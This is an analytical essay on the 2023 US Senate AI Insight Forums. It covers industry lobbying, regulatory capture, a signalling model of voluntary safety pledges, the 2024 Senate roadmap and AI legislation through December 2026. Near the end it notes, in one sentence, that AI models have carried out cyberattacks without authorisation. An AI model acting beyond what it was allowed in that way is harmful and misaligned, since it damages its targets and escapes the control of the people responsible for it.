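Young saw more agreement than this suggests. Before the seventh forum, he said he was "frankly a little surprised" by how little disagreement there was over the government's role and the protection of workers. He was well placed to judge, as a Republican who had said he joined partly to stop Congress from acting too broadly. But three of the four people asking questions were his co-hosts, and a senator who disagreed could not say so in the room. Capps also saw friction only between guests, not between senators. Young did expect labour to be the hardest subject, and this proved true at the seventh forum, where the actors' union wanted a federal right for people to control digital copies of their voice and likeness, while the film studios wanted any such law to be narrow, to protect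 free speech.

By the fifth forum, Schumer was describing a more modest aim than he had in June. He told the guests that the goal was "not to leave with a single solution" but to better understand AI's challenges and opportunities for democracy (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*). That is a reasonable goal for a two-hour meeting, though nobody could fail to meet it.

### Signs that senators learned something

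If senators learned from the forums, their later actions should show it, for example in a vote against an earlier position, a guest's idea put into a bill, or sharper questions at the next hearing. Most of the evidence is weaker and consists of people, such as Lummis and Young, saying that they learned.

Capps was surprised by how well informed the senators were and how directly they went to the problem of explaining an AI system's decisions, which was his field. The four hosts asked the questions, though, so his praise mostly applies to them, and they had already sat through six forums with help from their staff. They may well have learned a lot, but they were also the senators who cared most about AI to begin with.

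Young's interview with a16z contains the clearest claim that other senators changed their minds. After hearing from the experts, he said, his colleagues generally accepted that Congress needed to regulate AI but with a "light touch". He thought the forums had helped to "keep certain colleagues honest" who might otherwise have pushed ahead with aggressive rules. He named nobody, and he had wanted a light touch from the start. If he is right, the forums did affect opinion in the Senate, but senators would have behaved the same way whether they had learned that strict rules would do harm or had simply been persuaded by the industry.

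Bills are an easier test, but their timing makes it hard to credit the forums for them. The four hosts introduced their own AI bill around the time they announced the second forum, after holding only one. Hawley, Blumenthal and Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota had all put forward proposals by the day of the first. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Commerce Committee, did tell Axios that the forum was speeding up her committee's work by gathering so much input from the main players. In December, Rounds said that the hosts were considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023). Later that month, Axios (2023) judged that it was not much clearer how Congress would handle AI than six months earlier.

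Senator Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, wrote in September 2026 that task forces, caucuses and working groups had helped lawmakers learn about AI, according to Keith (2026) in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. He still wanted a dedicated committee because he thought such groups could not build expertise or oversee the industry for long. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who attended several of the forums, also proposed a select committee that November. He said Congress had made too little progress since the meetings of 2023 and people had the impression that "we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

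## The case against: executives attend to shape or delay the rules

Hickenlooper complained that people think Congress hasn't done anything, but that would not bother a company that wanted Congress to do nothing. Some critics suspect that executives attend because it takes only a day and makes binding rules look less urgent. Others suspect that the companies do want rules, so long as they help to write them. Either way, executives must gain something by attending, and so must the politicians who invite them and the critics who also attend.

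### What executives gain

Access is the obvious benefit, although the biggest companies already have a lot of it. Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI paid for 324 lobbyists between April and June 2026, about three for every five members of Congress, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Companies must disclose what they spend on federal lobbying, and their filings show how much the sums have grown since the quarter of the first Senate forum:

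| Company | July–September 2023 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.1 million | nearly $6 million |
| Google (Alphabet) | $3 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2.3 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | at least $50,000 | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $380,000 in the whole of 2023 | $1.2 million |

The 2026 figures are from Issue One. Those for 2023 are from Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023), except OpenAI's, which is from PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025). The figures cover all lobbying, including on tax and children's online safety, so they don't show how much Meta or Google spends on AI. The growth at Anthropic and OpenAI is easier to interpret because AI is their whole business. Both set records between July and September 2026, at $2.11 million and $1.53 million respectively. Nvidia spent $2.15 million in those three months, compared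 with $640,000 in all of 2024. However, it uses a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

Most of the people lobbying on AI work for business. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House disclosures for mentions of AI, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that the number of lobbyists working on these issues rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 2,210 in 2023 and 3,570 in 2025. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the hirings in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady, who work for the consumer group Public Citizen, say this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their count, which includes anyone who reported lobbying on AI even once in the year, does not establish that effect, but it shows that the surge began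 in 2023, the year of the forums, when senators were promising to act.

A chief executive at the first forum could address most of the Senate in one morning without asking for anything. Varun Krovi, who lobbies for an AI safety group, explained in ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* that teaching lawmakers builds trust because the lobbyist isn't asking them to support or oppose a bill. The Senate majority leader had already presented the executives at the forums as teachers. According to the same report, the industry's lobbyists mainly want to persuade Washington that fears about AI are overblown and that the United States needn't follow the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers and lobbyists judged the campaign a success because no bill had advanced.

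Some executives get more exclusive access. According to Issue One, the White House intervened to spare Zuckerberg and Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing in July 2026 on child safety and on misstatements to Congress. Two months later, both men had lunch at the White House and signed the accord. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, thinks the companies bought this protection, but the sequence of events does not prove it.

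The clearest example of guests seeking business is the ninth forum, on national security. Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official who attended, told Miller that the technology firms largely pushed for reforms that would make the Pentagon a better customer for their products. These firms included Shield AI and Scale AI, which reported spending $1.4 million and $1.2 million a year on lobbying, according to *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, an analysis by the research group OpenSecrets that Truthout reprinted.

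A supplier can properly tell senators that the Pentagon buys badly, and may be right, but it has no reason to object to lax AI rules for its own customers. The ACLU's written statement warned of a "two-tiered approach", in which most federal agencies would face strict rules on AI while military and intelligence agencies enjoyed sweeping exemptions. Companies that sell to the exempt agencies gain from that arrangement, and at the ninth forum they far outnumbered the people likely to object to it.

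Government can also improve a company's reputation. Tony Samp, a lobbyist whose clients include OpenAI, called it both a "gigantic potential customer" and a "public validator" of new technology, PYMNTS reported. In November 2023, Microsoft announced promises on deepfakes and election information the day before the forum on elections, and Meta announced rules for labelling AI in political advertisements the next day. Both companies were represented at the forum. Amy Klobuchar, who was sponsoring bills on the subject, welcomed the announcements but said "we can't just rely on voluntary steps".

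Microsoft endorsed Klobuchar's bill to ban deceptive AI content about candidates in political advertisements, so it was not simply trying to head off a law. But the bill would mostly have bound the people who make the advertisements. A company can sincerely support a rule that places little burden on it, and senators need to notice when one does.

### What hosts and critics gain

Politicians gain publicity and can be seen to act without winning a vote. Trump compared the 2026 accord to a constitution, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reported that he announced it a few weeks before the midterm elections, when voters were angry about data centres and lawmakers faced pressure to curb AI. Trump wanted both fast AI development and calmer voters, and a one-page voluntary agreement may have served those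 aims better than a bill.

Sunak was in a similar position in 2023. He argued that it is hard to regulate something you don't fully understand, and hosting a summit let him lead on AI without proposing a law. In King's College London's *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Mercedes Bunz, who studies digital culture, found it "astonishing" that Britain was leaving the work of government to businesses. Raquel Iniesta, a statistician at the same university, thought the summit had exceeded expectations and welcomed its agreement on testing models before release. If Iniesta is right, Sunak achieved something useful even though he was after publicity.

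Schumer had similar reasons to want famous guests, and some journalists called the first forum "scripted political theater", according to Miller. But publicity also helps a senator who wants a law, so Schumer's interest in publicity is little evidence of whether he wanted one.

Critics of the industry get to speak directly to powerful people. Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, addressed government leaders and company executives on the second day at Bletchley. In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2*, Kak (2023) complained of being one of "woefully few civil society voices" in the room and argued that the drive for ever larger models would entrench the few companies that control the chips, cloud computing and data. At the Senate's elections forum, with an Adobe director in the room, Yaël Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation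 League brought up a news report that Adobe had been selling fake AI images of the war in Gaza. Adobe had labelled the images as synthetic, so Eisenstat could use the case to show senators that labels don't stop such images from spreading.

Critics who attend make the meeting look balanced. Schumer could call his first guest list "balanced and diverse" only because it included guests such as Deborah Raji, who had predicted that many of the chief executives would act as "talking heads" for their communications teams. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told The Daily Beast that "we don't let the fox design the henhouse", and then attended the second forum. Neither seems naive for attending, because if they had stayed away, the senators would have heard only from the executives.

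### What a promise can tell outsiders

Executives who attend often sign something or announce a promise, but this is no evidence that their company is careful if careless companies would do the same. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, half are careless, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. If signing a government's safety pledge earns goodwill and costs nothing, both kinds of company will sign. Outsiders should therefore still think a company that signs has an even chance of being careful.

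Suppose signing means letting in an outside auditor. The burden on a careful company is 2, mostly in staff time. It is 10 for a careless company, because the auditor will find problems that the company then has to fix or explain.

| | Free pledge | Pledge with an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 5 − 0 = 5, so it signs | 5 − 2 = 3, so it signs |
| Careless company | 5 − 0 = 5, so it signs | 5 − 10 = −5, so it refuses |

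Only the careful company signs the second pledge, because the goodwill is worth more than the audit costs a careful company but less than it costs a careless one. Outsiders can therefore tell from the signature that the company is careful. With a weak audit, a careless company may sign too. If the company chooses its own auditor and the report stays private, the cost to a careless company might fall to 3, and it would gain 2 by signing. The host also learns less from signatures when it rewards signatories more generously. If signing also helps to win a government contract worth another 7, the careless company gains 12, pays 10 and signs.

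Signatories of the White House accord agreed to partner with an "independent external auditor", AP reported. But AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, points out that the accord names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. It also argues that all the signatories already had the controls that the accord describes. If so, the accord would require little of a careless company, and signing it is about as much evidence of caution as signing a pledge that requires nothing. Musk, who signed, described the arrangement as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought was at least better than grading only their own.

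OpenAI sent a stronger signal the day before the lunch, when it said it was holding back its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed internal safety tests. Delaying a product costs sales, so a careless company would be less willing to do it. But outsiders could not see how badly the model had done, and if the results were bad enough, it might not have been fit to sell anyway.

### How the industry described AI to senators

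Executives can also influence rules by shaping how senators think about the problem. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this influence in six hearings on AI that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. These hearings were public and had transcripts, so a researcher could analyze them in a way that outsiders can't analyze the closed forums. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses by affiliation, then picked out passages of about three lines from 15 hours of testimony and grouped them into themes.

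Three ideas kept coming up: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in the service of American values. Leach argues that industry witnesses promoted these ideas, senators adopted them, and strict rules came to seem unreasonable. Altman, for example, told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer, but that its current systems could not. At the second, Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without that qualification. He also said he did not think a pause in AI development was going to happen, a view that would probably make a senator less likely to spend time designing one.

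The study shows that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but its evidence that the senators got this from the executives is less convincing. Leach pairs a remark by William Dally of Nvidia, that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", with a nearly identical one by the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from him. Leach also quotes Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI could be worth $14 quadrillion, to show how widely people shared the industry's optimism. Yet Russell was an academic who had signed the letter calling for a pause. He and the senators may each have had their own reasons for believing in the benefits.

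Leach writes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and counts ten of sixteen as industry. But the study's appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight simply as current members of the technology industry. Adding former employees and academics with industry links brings the total to 13. The added witnesses include Yoshua Bengio, who had also signed the pause letter.

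The hearings did not put Blumenthal off regulation either. He and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, responded by proposing a licensing agency. The industry's way of talking may have kept senators from considering a pause while leaving them open to licensing, which would still be a lot of influence. The study can't show whether this happened, because it gives representative examples and does not count how often senators pushed back.

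### Rules that suit the industry

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone behaving badly. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lawmakers who know they lack expertise look for people who have it, and much of it comes from the dominant companies, which have their own interests. The risk is greatest where technology changes fast, regulators know less than companies do, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Schumer invited the executives because legislators were starting from scratch, which is also the reason to worry about what the executives would tell them.

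The linguist Emily Bender told The Daily Beast that it is a "myth" that only the people who build AI know enough about it to inform regulation. But even lawmakers who agree with her may hear little from anyone outside the industry. Max Tegmark, a physicist turned AI researcher at MIT who attended the second forum, told ABC News that an academic competing with the industry's lobbyists is like someone trying to explain something "in the front row of a heavy metal concert".

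AI Central applies the capture argument to the 2026 accord, which said that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations". If Congress did so, the six signatories would already be complying with rules they wrote themselves, while smaller developers would have to pay for new audit systems and board committees. Andrew Ferguson, who was also at the lunch, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. According to AI Central, he has similarly described the big developers' safety campaign as a "moat" to keep competitors out.

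The argument is plausible, since an audit probably costs a small company a bigger share of its income than a large one. But Congress has not turned the accord into law, and it could exempt small developers if it did. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture, also makes two points that weaken the usual account of capture. It argues that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of asking for new ones, and that lawyers, hospitals and universities might also capture a regulator to protect their jobs and income from AI.

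By Miller's account, the guests at the eighth Senate forum also rejected the capture theory. Only about six of the 17 worked for AI companies or invested in them, and the others included Russell, Bengio and a union official, so it would be too cynical to say the industry was clearing itself. But none of the guests could observe the companies' motives, and a quick dismissal in a two-hour meeting is weak evidence.

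### What the zeros can prove

Critics of the industry prefer another piece of evidence from the same forum. Russell recalled that the guests who put the risk of catastrophe at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He told Miller he was disappointed by "how much people's interests dictate their beliefs". There is no public record of all the answers, so the claim rests on his recollection.

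Suppose that four guests said zero and that all four were among the six with money in AI. If money had nothing to do with the answers, the chance of this would be 15 in 2,380, or about one in 160, so a pattern like the one Russell described is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the beliefs may have come before the money, since someone who thinks AI might kill everybody is less likely to start a fund that invests in it. Guests may also have said zero without believing it. To tell these explanations apart, one would need to know what the same people thought before they took the job or made the investment.

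The rule probably had exceptions, too. OpenAI and Anthropic each had someone at the forum, and both companies' chief executives had signed a statement that year calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Anthropic has since warned of existential risks in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Hürriyet Daily News reported. Prospectuses tend to list every danger, partly to protect companies from lawsuits, but a firm whose interests dictated that the risk was zero would be unlikely to include that warning.

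Russell's observation is also hard to reconcile with the other main criticism of the industry. Peta Masters, a computer scientist at King's College London, thinks the leading developers have an interest in "hyping the dangers" to stay "in the driver's seat" when governments make decisions. If she is right, people with a financial stake should have given Schumer high numbers. The two accounts can both be true only if they describe different companies. An investor with money in many start-ups might want lawmakers to relax, while a leading developer might want them to worry and ask for its advice. In that case, a senator would be wrong to discount everything the industry says about risk, because the direction of the bias depends on who is speaking.

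Russell made a better argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He said people are entitled to be sceptical of the risk if they already know how to control very capable AI. He recalled that many guests told the senators there was no risk, but none claimed to know how to control such AI.

### Companies that disagree, and companies that ask for rules

The capture argument is weaker if companies want different things, as they often do. The week before the second forum, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that, by Miller's account, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder. Microsoft, by contrast, had endorsed licences for AI. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, came to the sixth forum expecting an argument between companies that share their models openly and "big cloud-based AI labs" that keep theirs closed. He thought some people had used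 fear of future risks to attack open models, possibly out of self-interest. To his surprise, the forum wasn't divisive on the subject.

Although they compete, Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen's firm all opposed state AI laws, which they said would make compliance difficult, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. If the industry had captured Congress, it should have won on this issue, because the companies agreed and spent heavily. Yet Transformer's *A deal not worth making* noted that supporters of a moratorium on state laws couldn't find even 50 votes for it in the Senate. They did better with Trump, who signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit such laws. By then the White House probably needed little persuading. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* (2026) reported that the administration's wish to see the leading AI companies succeed had largely displaced talk of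 regulating them.

Some executives have asked for binding rules. According to IAPP's *US Senate hearing showcases consensus for AI guardrails*, Altman told senators in May 2023 that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent harm. He also said that new laws shouldn't stop innovation by smaller companies and open-source developers, though someone who wanted rules to keep out competitors should want the opposite. Leach reads this as rhetoric, since appeals to small business have often served big ones. That reading may be right, but it means that nothing Altman could have said would count in his favour.

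By 2026 Amodei had become one of the most outspoken people calling for a slowdown in AI development, according to AP. AI Central reports that the companies spent September demanding binding federal oversight and that OpenAI dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. At the end of the month they signed an accord that contained less than any of them had publicly demanded. A critic could conclude that the demands were for show, but the companies may have signed the most that Trump, who preferred light regulation, would agree to. After the lunch, Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

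A company risks little by publicly asking for regulation when Congress seems unlikely to pass any, so the request is weak evidence that it wants rules, as is a pledge that carries no risk. Lobbying for a particular bill in private would be stronger evidence. TIME (2024) reported that companies which had sounded cooperative in public tended to argue in private for permissive or voluntary rules. That was two years before the calls for a slowdown, and the companies may have changed their minds since. The lobbying filings for the quarter of the accord don't settle the question, because a filing lists the subjects a company raised but need not include its position on them. OpenAI's covers safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information, and Anthropic's names several bills, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

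## What the Senate forums led to in Congress

No company made a promise at the first Senate forum, though three of those represented had made promises to the White House the day before. Schumer was aiming for a law, so the lack of promises was not a failure. But it means the forums have to be judged mainly by what Congress did next.

### The hosts' first bill

The four hosts introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (2023), or S. 3050, on 17 October 2023, a week before the second forum. Its main provisions would require five financial regulators to report on gaps in their knowledge of AI, and the Pentagon to set up a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding flaws, for the AI models it was adopting. The Pentagon would also have to study the weaknesses of military AI and report on how well the department shared data. The bill placed no duties on AI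 companies, except that Pentagon contracts would have to allow for the bug bounty.

These ideas predate the forums. In July 2023, two months before the first one, the Senate added measures on the same four subjects to its version of the annual defence bill. MeriTalk reported that Schumer boasted they were the senators' first AI legislation. Congress enacted the final defence bill that December. AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains a bug bounty section almost identical to the one in S. 3050 and a similar study of military AI. The financial regulators' report seems to have been dropped. It is not among the AI provisions listed in the law firm Akin's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), and the forums' hosts were still asking for it five months later.

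### The roadmap of May 2024

The four hosts of the forums, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published their roadmap on 15 May 2024. About 16 of the roadmap's 31 pages contain recommendations, and most of the rest list the forum guests. The most definite recommendation is that the government should spend at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence, with emergency funding until the ordinary budget reached that level. The figure came from the final report of the National Security Commission on AI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt and reported before the forums began. Schmidt proposed the same amount at the first forum.

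Each subject of the eight later forums has its own chapter. The chapters differ in how much the hosts themselves recommended and how much they left to the Senate's committees.

| Forum subject | What the hosts supported | What they left to committees |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | $32 billion a year; a bill to create shared computing resources for researchers | Help for start-ups |
| Workforce | A bill to measure how automation affects jobs | Retraining; immigration of skilled workers |
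| High-impact uses | Consistent use of existing law; the financial regulators' report | Requirements for high-risk uses; deepfakes of intimate images; a ban on social scoring |
| Elections | Labelling of AI-generated election content | How to bring it about |
| Privacy and liability | A comprehensive federal privacy law | Whether anyone needs new liability standards |
| Transparency and copyright | Voluntary labelling by online platforms | Disclosure rules; training data; protection of a person's voice and likeness |
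| Extreme risks | Testing by companies, which should hold back systems that fail industry standards | When the law should require tests before release |
| National security | More money and trained staff for military AI | Export controls on powerful AI; rules on autonomous weapons |

The forums' hosts named six pending bills. The parts they endorsed would fund research, collect data, order a report or help small businesses borrow money for software, and none would regulate an AI developer.

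The hosts also left some of what the guests had agreed on out of the roadmap. At the sixth forum, according to one guest, most of the others thought that whoever was best placed to prevent a harm should pay for it. The hosts asked committees to consider whether additional standards were needed at all, rather than asking one to write that rule into a bill. According to IAPP, Young told the Washington Post that the group had embraced vagueness where it had to, in order to reach agreement. IAPP also counted 32 uses of the word "legislation" in the roadmap but found few explicit calls for guardrails. If four senators, two from each party, needed to be vague to agree among themselves, they were a long way from a text that could win the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster.

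### The critics' reply and Schumer's answer

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the roadmap and promised to help carry it out. He had argued against licences for AI at the first forum, and the hosts did not propose any. Most civil society groups were disappointed or angry. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects their statements. Several critics had been guests at the forums. Suresh Venkatasubramanian compared the roadmap to a report a student hands in only to get a passing grade. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on AI rights in the Biden White House, complained that the hosts had started where many attempts at landmark legislation end, "whittled down by compromise". Spencer Overton, a law professor, found the word "bias" only three times, two of them in the appendix. Maya Wiley, who had attended the first forum, was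 less critical, calling the roadmap "a first small step".

On 20 May the privacy group EPIC (2024) and 52 other organisations and advocates answered with a "shadow report". Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024) names 13 contributors, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy and the AI Now Institute. It argued that Schumer was wrong to treat AI policy as a blank page, because researchers and affected communities had been documenting the harms for a decade. It also warned that a process with "industry in the driver's seat" was bound to fail the public, Axios (2024) reported. That phrase overstates industry's share of the guests at most of the forums after the first. It fits the roadmap better, since the hosts were definite about spending and tentative about nearly every restriction. Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group, supported many of the shadow report's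 aims but considered the roadmap an important step towards agreement between the parties.

Schumer replied that the critics had misunderstood the roadmap's purpose. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that he described it as a way to inform committees, which he hoped would "come out with bipartisan legislation that we can pass" before the end of the year. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) reports that about a week before publication he had already ruled out waiting for "one huge comprehensive plan". This was consistent with his speech of June 2023, but it was an odd outcome, because the hosts had justified the forums partly on the ground that AI "does not neatly fall into the jurisdiction of any single committee", and after eleven months they handed the subject back to several committees.

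Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further than most and called the forums a "stalling tactic". The forums probably did use up time in Congress, but they probably didn't prevent a law from passing. A Congress lasts two years, and this one had less than eight months left, with an election in between, when the roadmap came out. But committees could have moved AI bills at any time during the forums, and Hawley, Blumenthal and Klobuchar all had proposals ready before the first one. Congress did not pass those proposals in 2024 or 2025 either, after the forums had ended.

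### When a law counts as a result

Congress has enacted several measures on AI since 2023, but not all of them necessarily resulted from the forums. There is a strong case for crediting the forums with a measure if it was first proposed after they began, one of the four hosts pushed it through, and its text closely follows the roadmap.

| Law | Did the proposal predate the forums? | Did a host push it? | Does it match the roadmap? |
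|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act for 2024 (December 2023) | Yes, the Senate adopted it that July | Yes, Schumer | Not applicable, since it came first |
| Defence act for 2025 (December 2024) | Partly; earlier defence acts had similar AI sections | Schumer offered one amendment | Loosely, in promoting military AI |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (May 2025) | No, senators introduced it in June 2024 | No, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar led it | One sentence |

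Timing rules out the 2024 defence act as a result of the forums. Schumer's amendment to the 2025 act would have created a centre of excellence for AI weapons, according to Axios' *The tech provisions in the Senate NDAA amendment package* (2024), but the roadmap contains no such proposal. The final 2025 act mostly set up pilot programmes to help the armed forces adopt AI and did not substantially regulate how anyone used the technology, according to JD Supra's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*.

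The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the most interesting case because it binds companies. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The forums deserve a small share of the credit at most. Their hosts had supported "consideration of legislation" on such images in their roadmap, Cruz and Klobuchar introduced their bill a month later, and Schumer was still majority leader when the Senate first passed it in December 2024. But schoolgirls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them campaigned for the bill, and Melania Trump took it up in 2025. Congress probably did not need a closed meeting with chief executives to learn that making such pictures was wrong. The act's main duties also fall on the platforms that carry the images, not on the AI developers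 who filled many of the seats at the forums.

One section of the defence act for 2026 resembles the roadmap more closely. It requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. In the roadmap, the hosts had asked committees to define AGI and assess its risks. But AI companies were constantly talking about AGI by the time Congress passed the act, so the idea could have come from elsewhere.

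This rule can't detect a bill that the forums discouraged. Young believed the forums had made his colleagues more cautious about strict regulation. If he was right, part of the forums' effect was to keep a law from being written, which would look the same as failure.

### What stalled

The election bills had several advantages. Klobuchar had a proposal before the forums started, Microsoft supported it, the hosts devoted a session to the subject, and in May 2024 Schumer described Klobuchar as almost ready to go. The Senate Rules Committee took up three election bills on the day the roadmap appeared, but none became law before the November election. Senators must have had enough information about deepfakes by then, so more forums would not have helped.

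That Congress ended without enacting the emergency funding or any of the provisions the hosts had endorsed in the six pending bills. Meanwhile, the House held its own consultation through a task force of 12 members from each party, which Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, created in February 2024. The task force delivered its report on 17 December, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Jeffries's office. Its members thought it "unreasonable" to expect Congress to act at once, according to the Fox News headline *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*. In June 2025 Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat on the task force, still hoped Congress would take up its recommendations that year and called them "a great running start", according to Nextgov's *House AI Task Force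 member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025).

By then the argument in Congress had changed from how to regulate AI to whether states should be allowed to regulate it. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Its supporters tried again that autumn through the defence bill but failed, and Trump then issued his order against state laws.

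This dispute had hardly come up in the Senate's preparations. None of the nine forums was about state law, and the hosts took no position in the roadmap on whether federal AI rules should override it. Colorado's governor signed the first broad state law on AI two days after the roadmap came out. The hosts can't be blamed for missing a dispute that had barely started, but the omission shows how quickly a plan based on a few months of expert advice can become outdated about the obstacles a bill will face.

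### Congress in December 2026

Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, when Republicans controlled both chambers, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major current proposals on frontier models, none of which Congress has enacted. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations and would let the government block dangerous models.

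The bills differ in how far they go. The revised FRONTIER Act, from Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent organisations to check models. The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, is the strictest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally, and would let officials limit how fast a developer's models gained new abilities.

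None of the four Senate hosts is the lead sponsor of any of these proposals. The link to the House task force is clearer. Its Republican chairman, Jay Obernolte, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and two of the three people behind the SAFE AI Act, Beyer and Jacobs, were members. All three worked on the subject together for most of a year and have since written bills about it, which is at least the kind of result Schumer hoped for from his committees. The proposals address a question the hosts left open, which is when the law should require tests before release. But the behaviour of AI models since then, including cyberattacks they carried out without authorisation, has given legislators more pressing reasons to ask it.

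Export controls on chips may pass sooner. Lawmakers from both parties began pushing to add them to the 2027 defence bill after the scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Johnson and Jeffries both support the idea. One of the bills that lawmakers are drawing on would require security features in exported chips, which the hosts had asked committees to look into. Under the rule above, that bill would be a reasonable match with the roadmap, but the scandal clearly got it moving.

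### Why there is still no law on frontier models

Elections explain some of the delay. Axios noted that by September 2024 the defence bill was one of the few ways left to pass any policy before the Congress ended. But Congress also passed no rules for developers of frontier models in 2025, which was not an election year. The 2026 campaign seems to have helped. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

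Party control explains more. When the forums and the roadmap were recent, Democrats controlled the Senate and Republicans the House, so any law needed both parties. Republicans then won both chambers and the White House, but their leaders mostly did not want restrictions. In March 2026, Johnson described his approach as "regulate only where we must" (Speaker Johnson's office, 2026). Four days earlier, he and other Republican leaders had promised to work with Democrats to enact the White House's AI framework (Salcedo, 2026, *Johnson Says GOP to Work With Democrats to Implement AI Policy*). Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, according to Duball. But even with full control, Republicans did not get the ban on state laws that many of them wanted, so party alone cannot explain the outcome.

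The dispute over state law is probably the main obstacle to a federal AI law. Companies and many Republicans want one national standard. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* reasonably argues that developers build a system in one state and sell it in all fifty, and that people's protection shouldn't depend on their zip code. Opponents fear that Congress would cancel strong state laws and replace them with weak federal ones. In the case of the FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and Obernolte, who led the original, has not signed on to it. Trahan also changed other provisions, including the rules on reporting incidents, so state law may not be his only objection.

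After attending the White House lunch in September 2026, Johnson told reporters that progress in AI had "rendered obsolete" the principles and solutions in the House task force's report, and that consensus was "elusive", Duball reported. He had a point about the technology, since the best models of December 2024 were far weaker than those of 2026. But some of the report's concerns still apply. The task force had asked for guardrails against flawed and discriminatory decisions by AI, and people still lose jobs and loans because of such decisions. A law can also allow for regular updates as AI changes, as the four Senate hosts suggested in 2024. As Speaker, Johnson largely decides which bills the House votes on, so he could have tested whether there was consensus by bringing up one of the eleven that had cleared committee.

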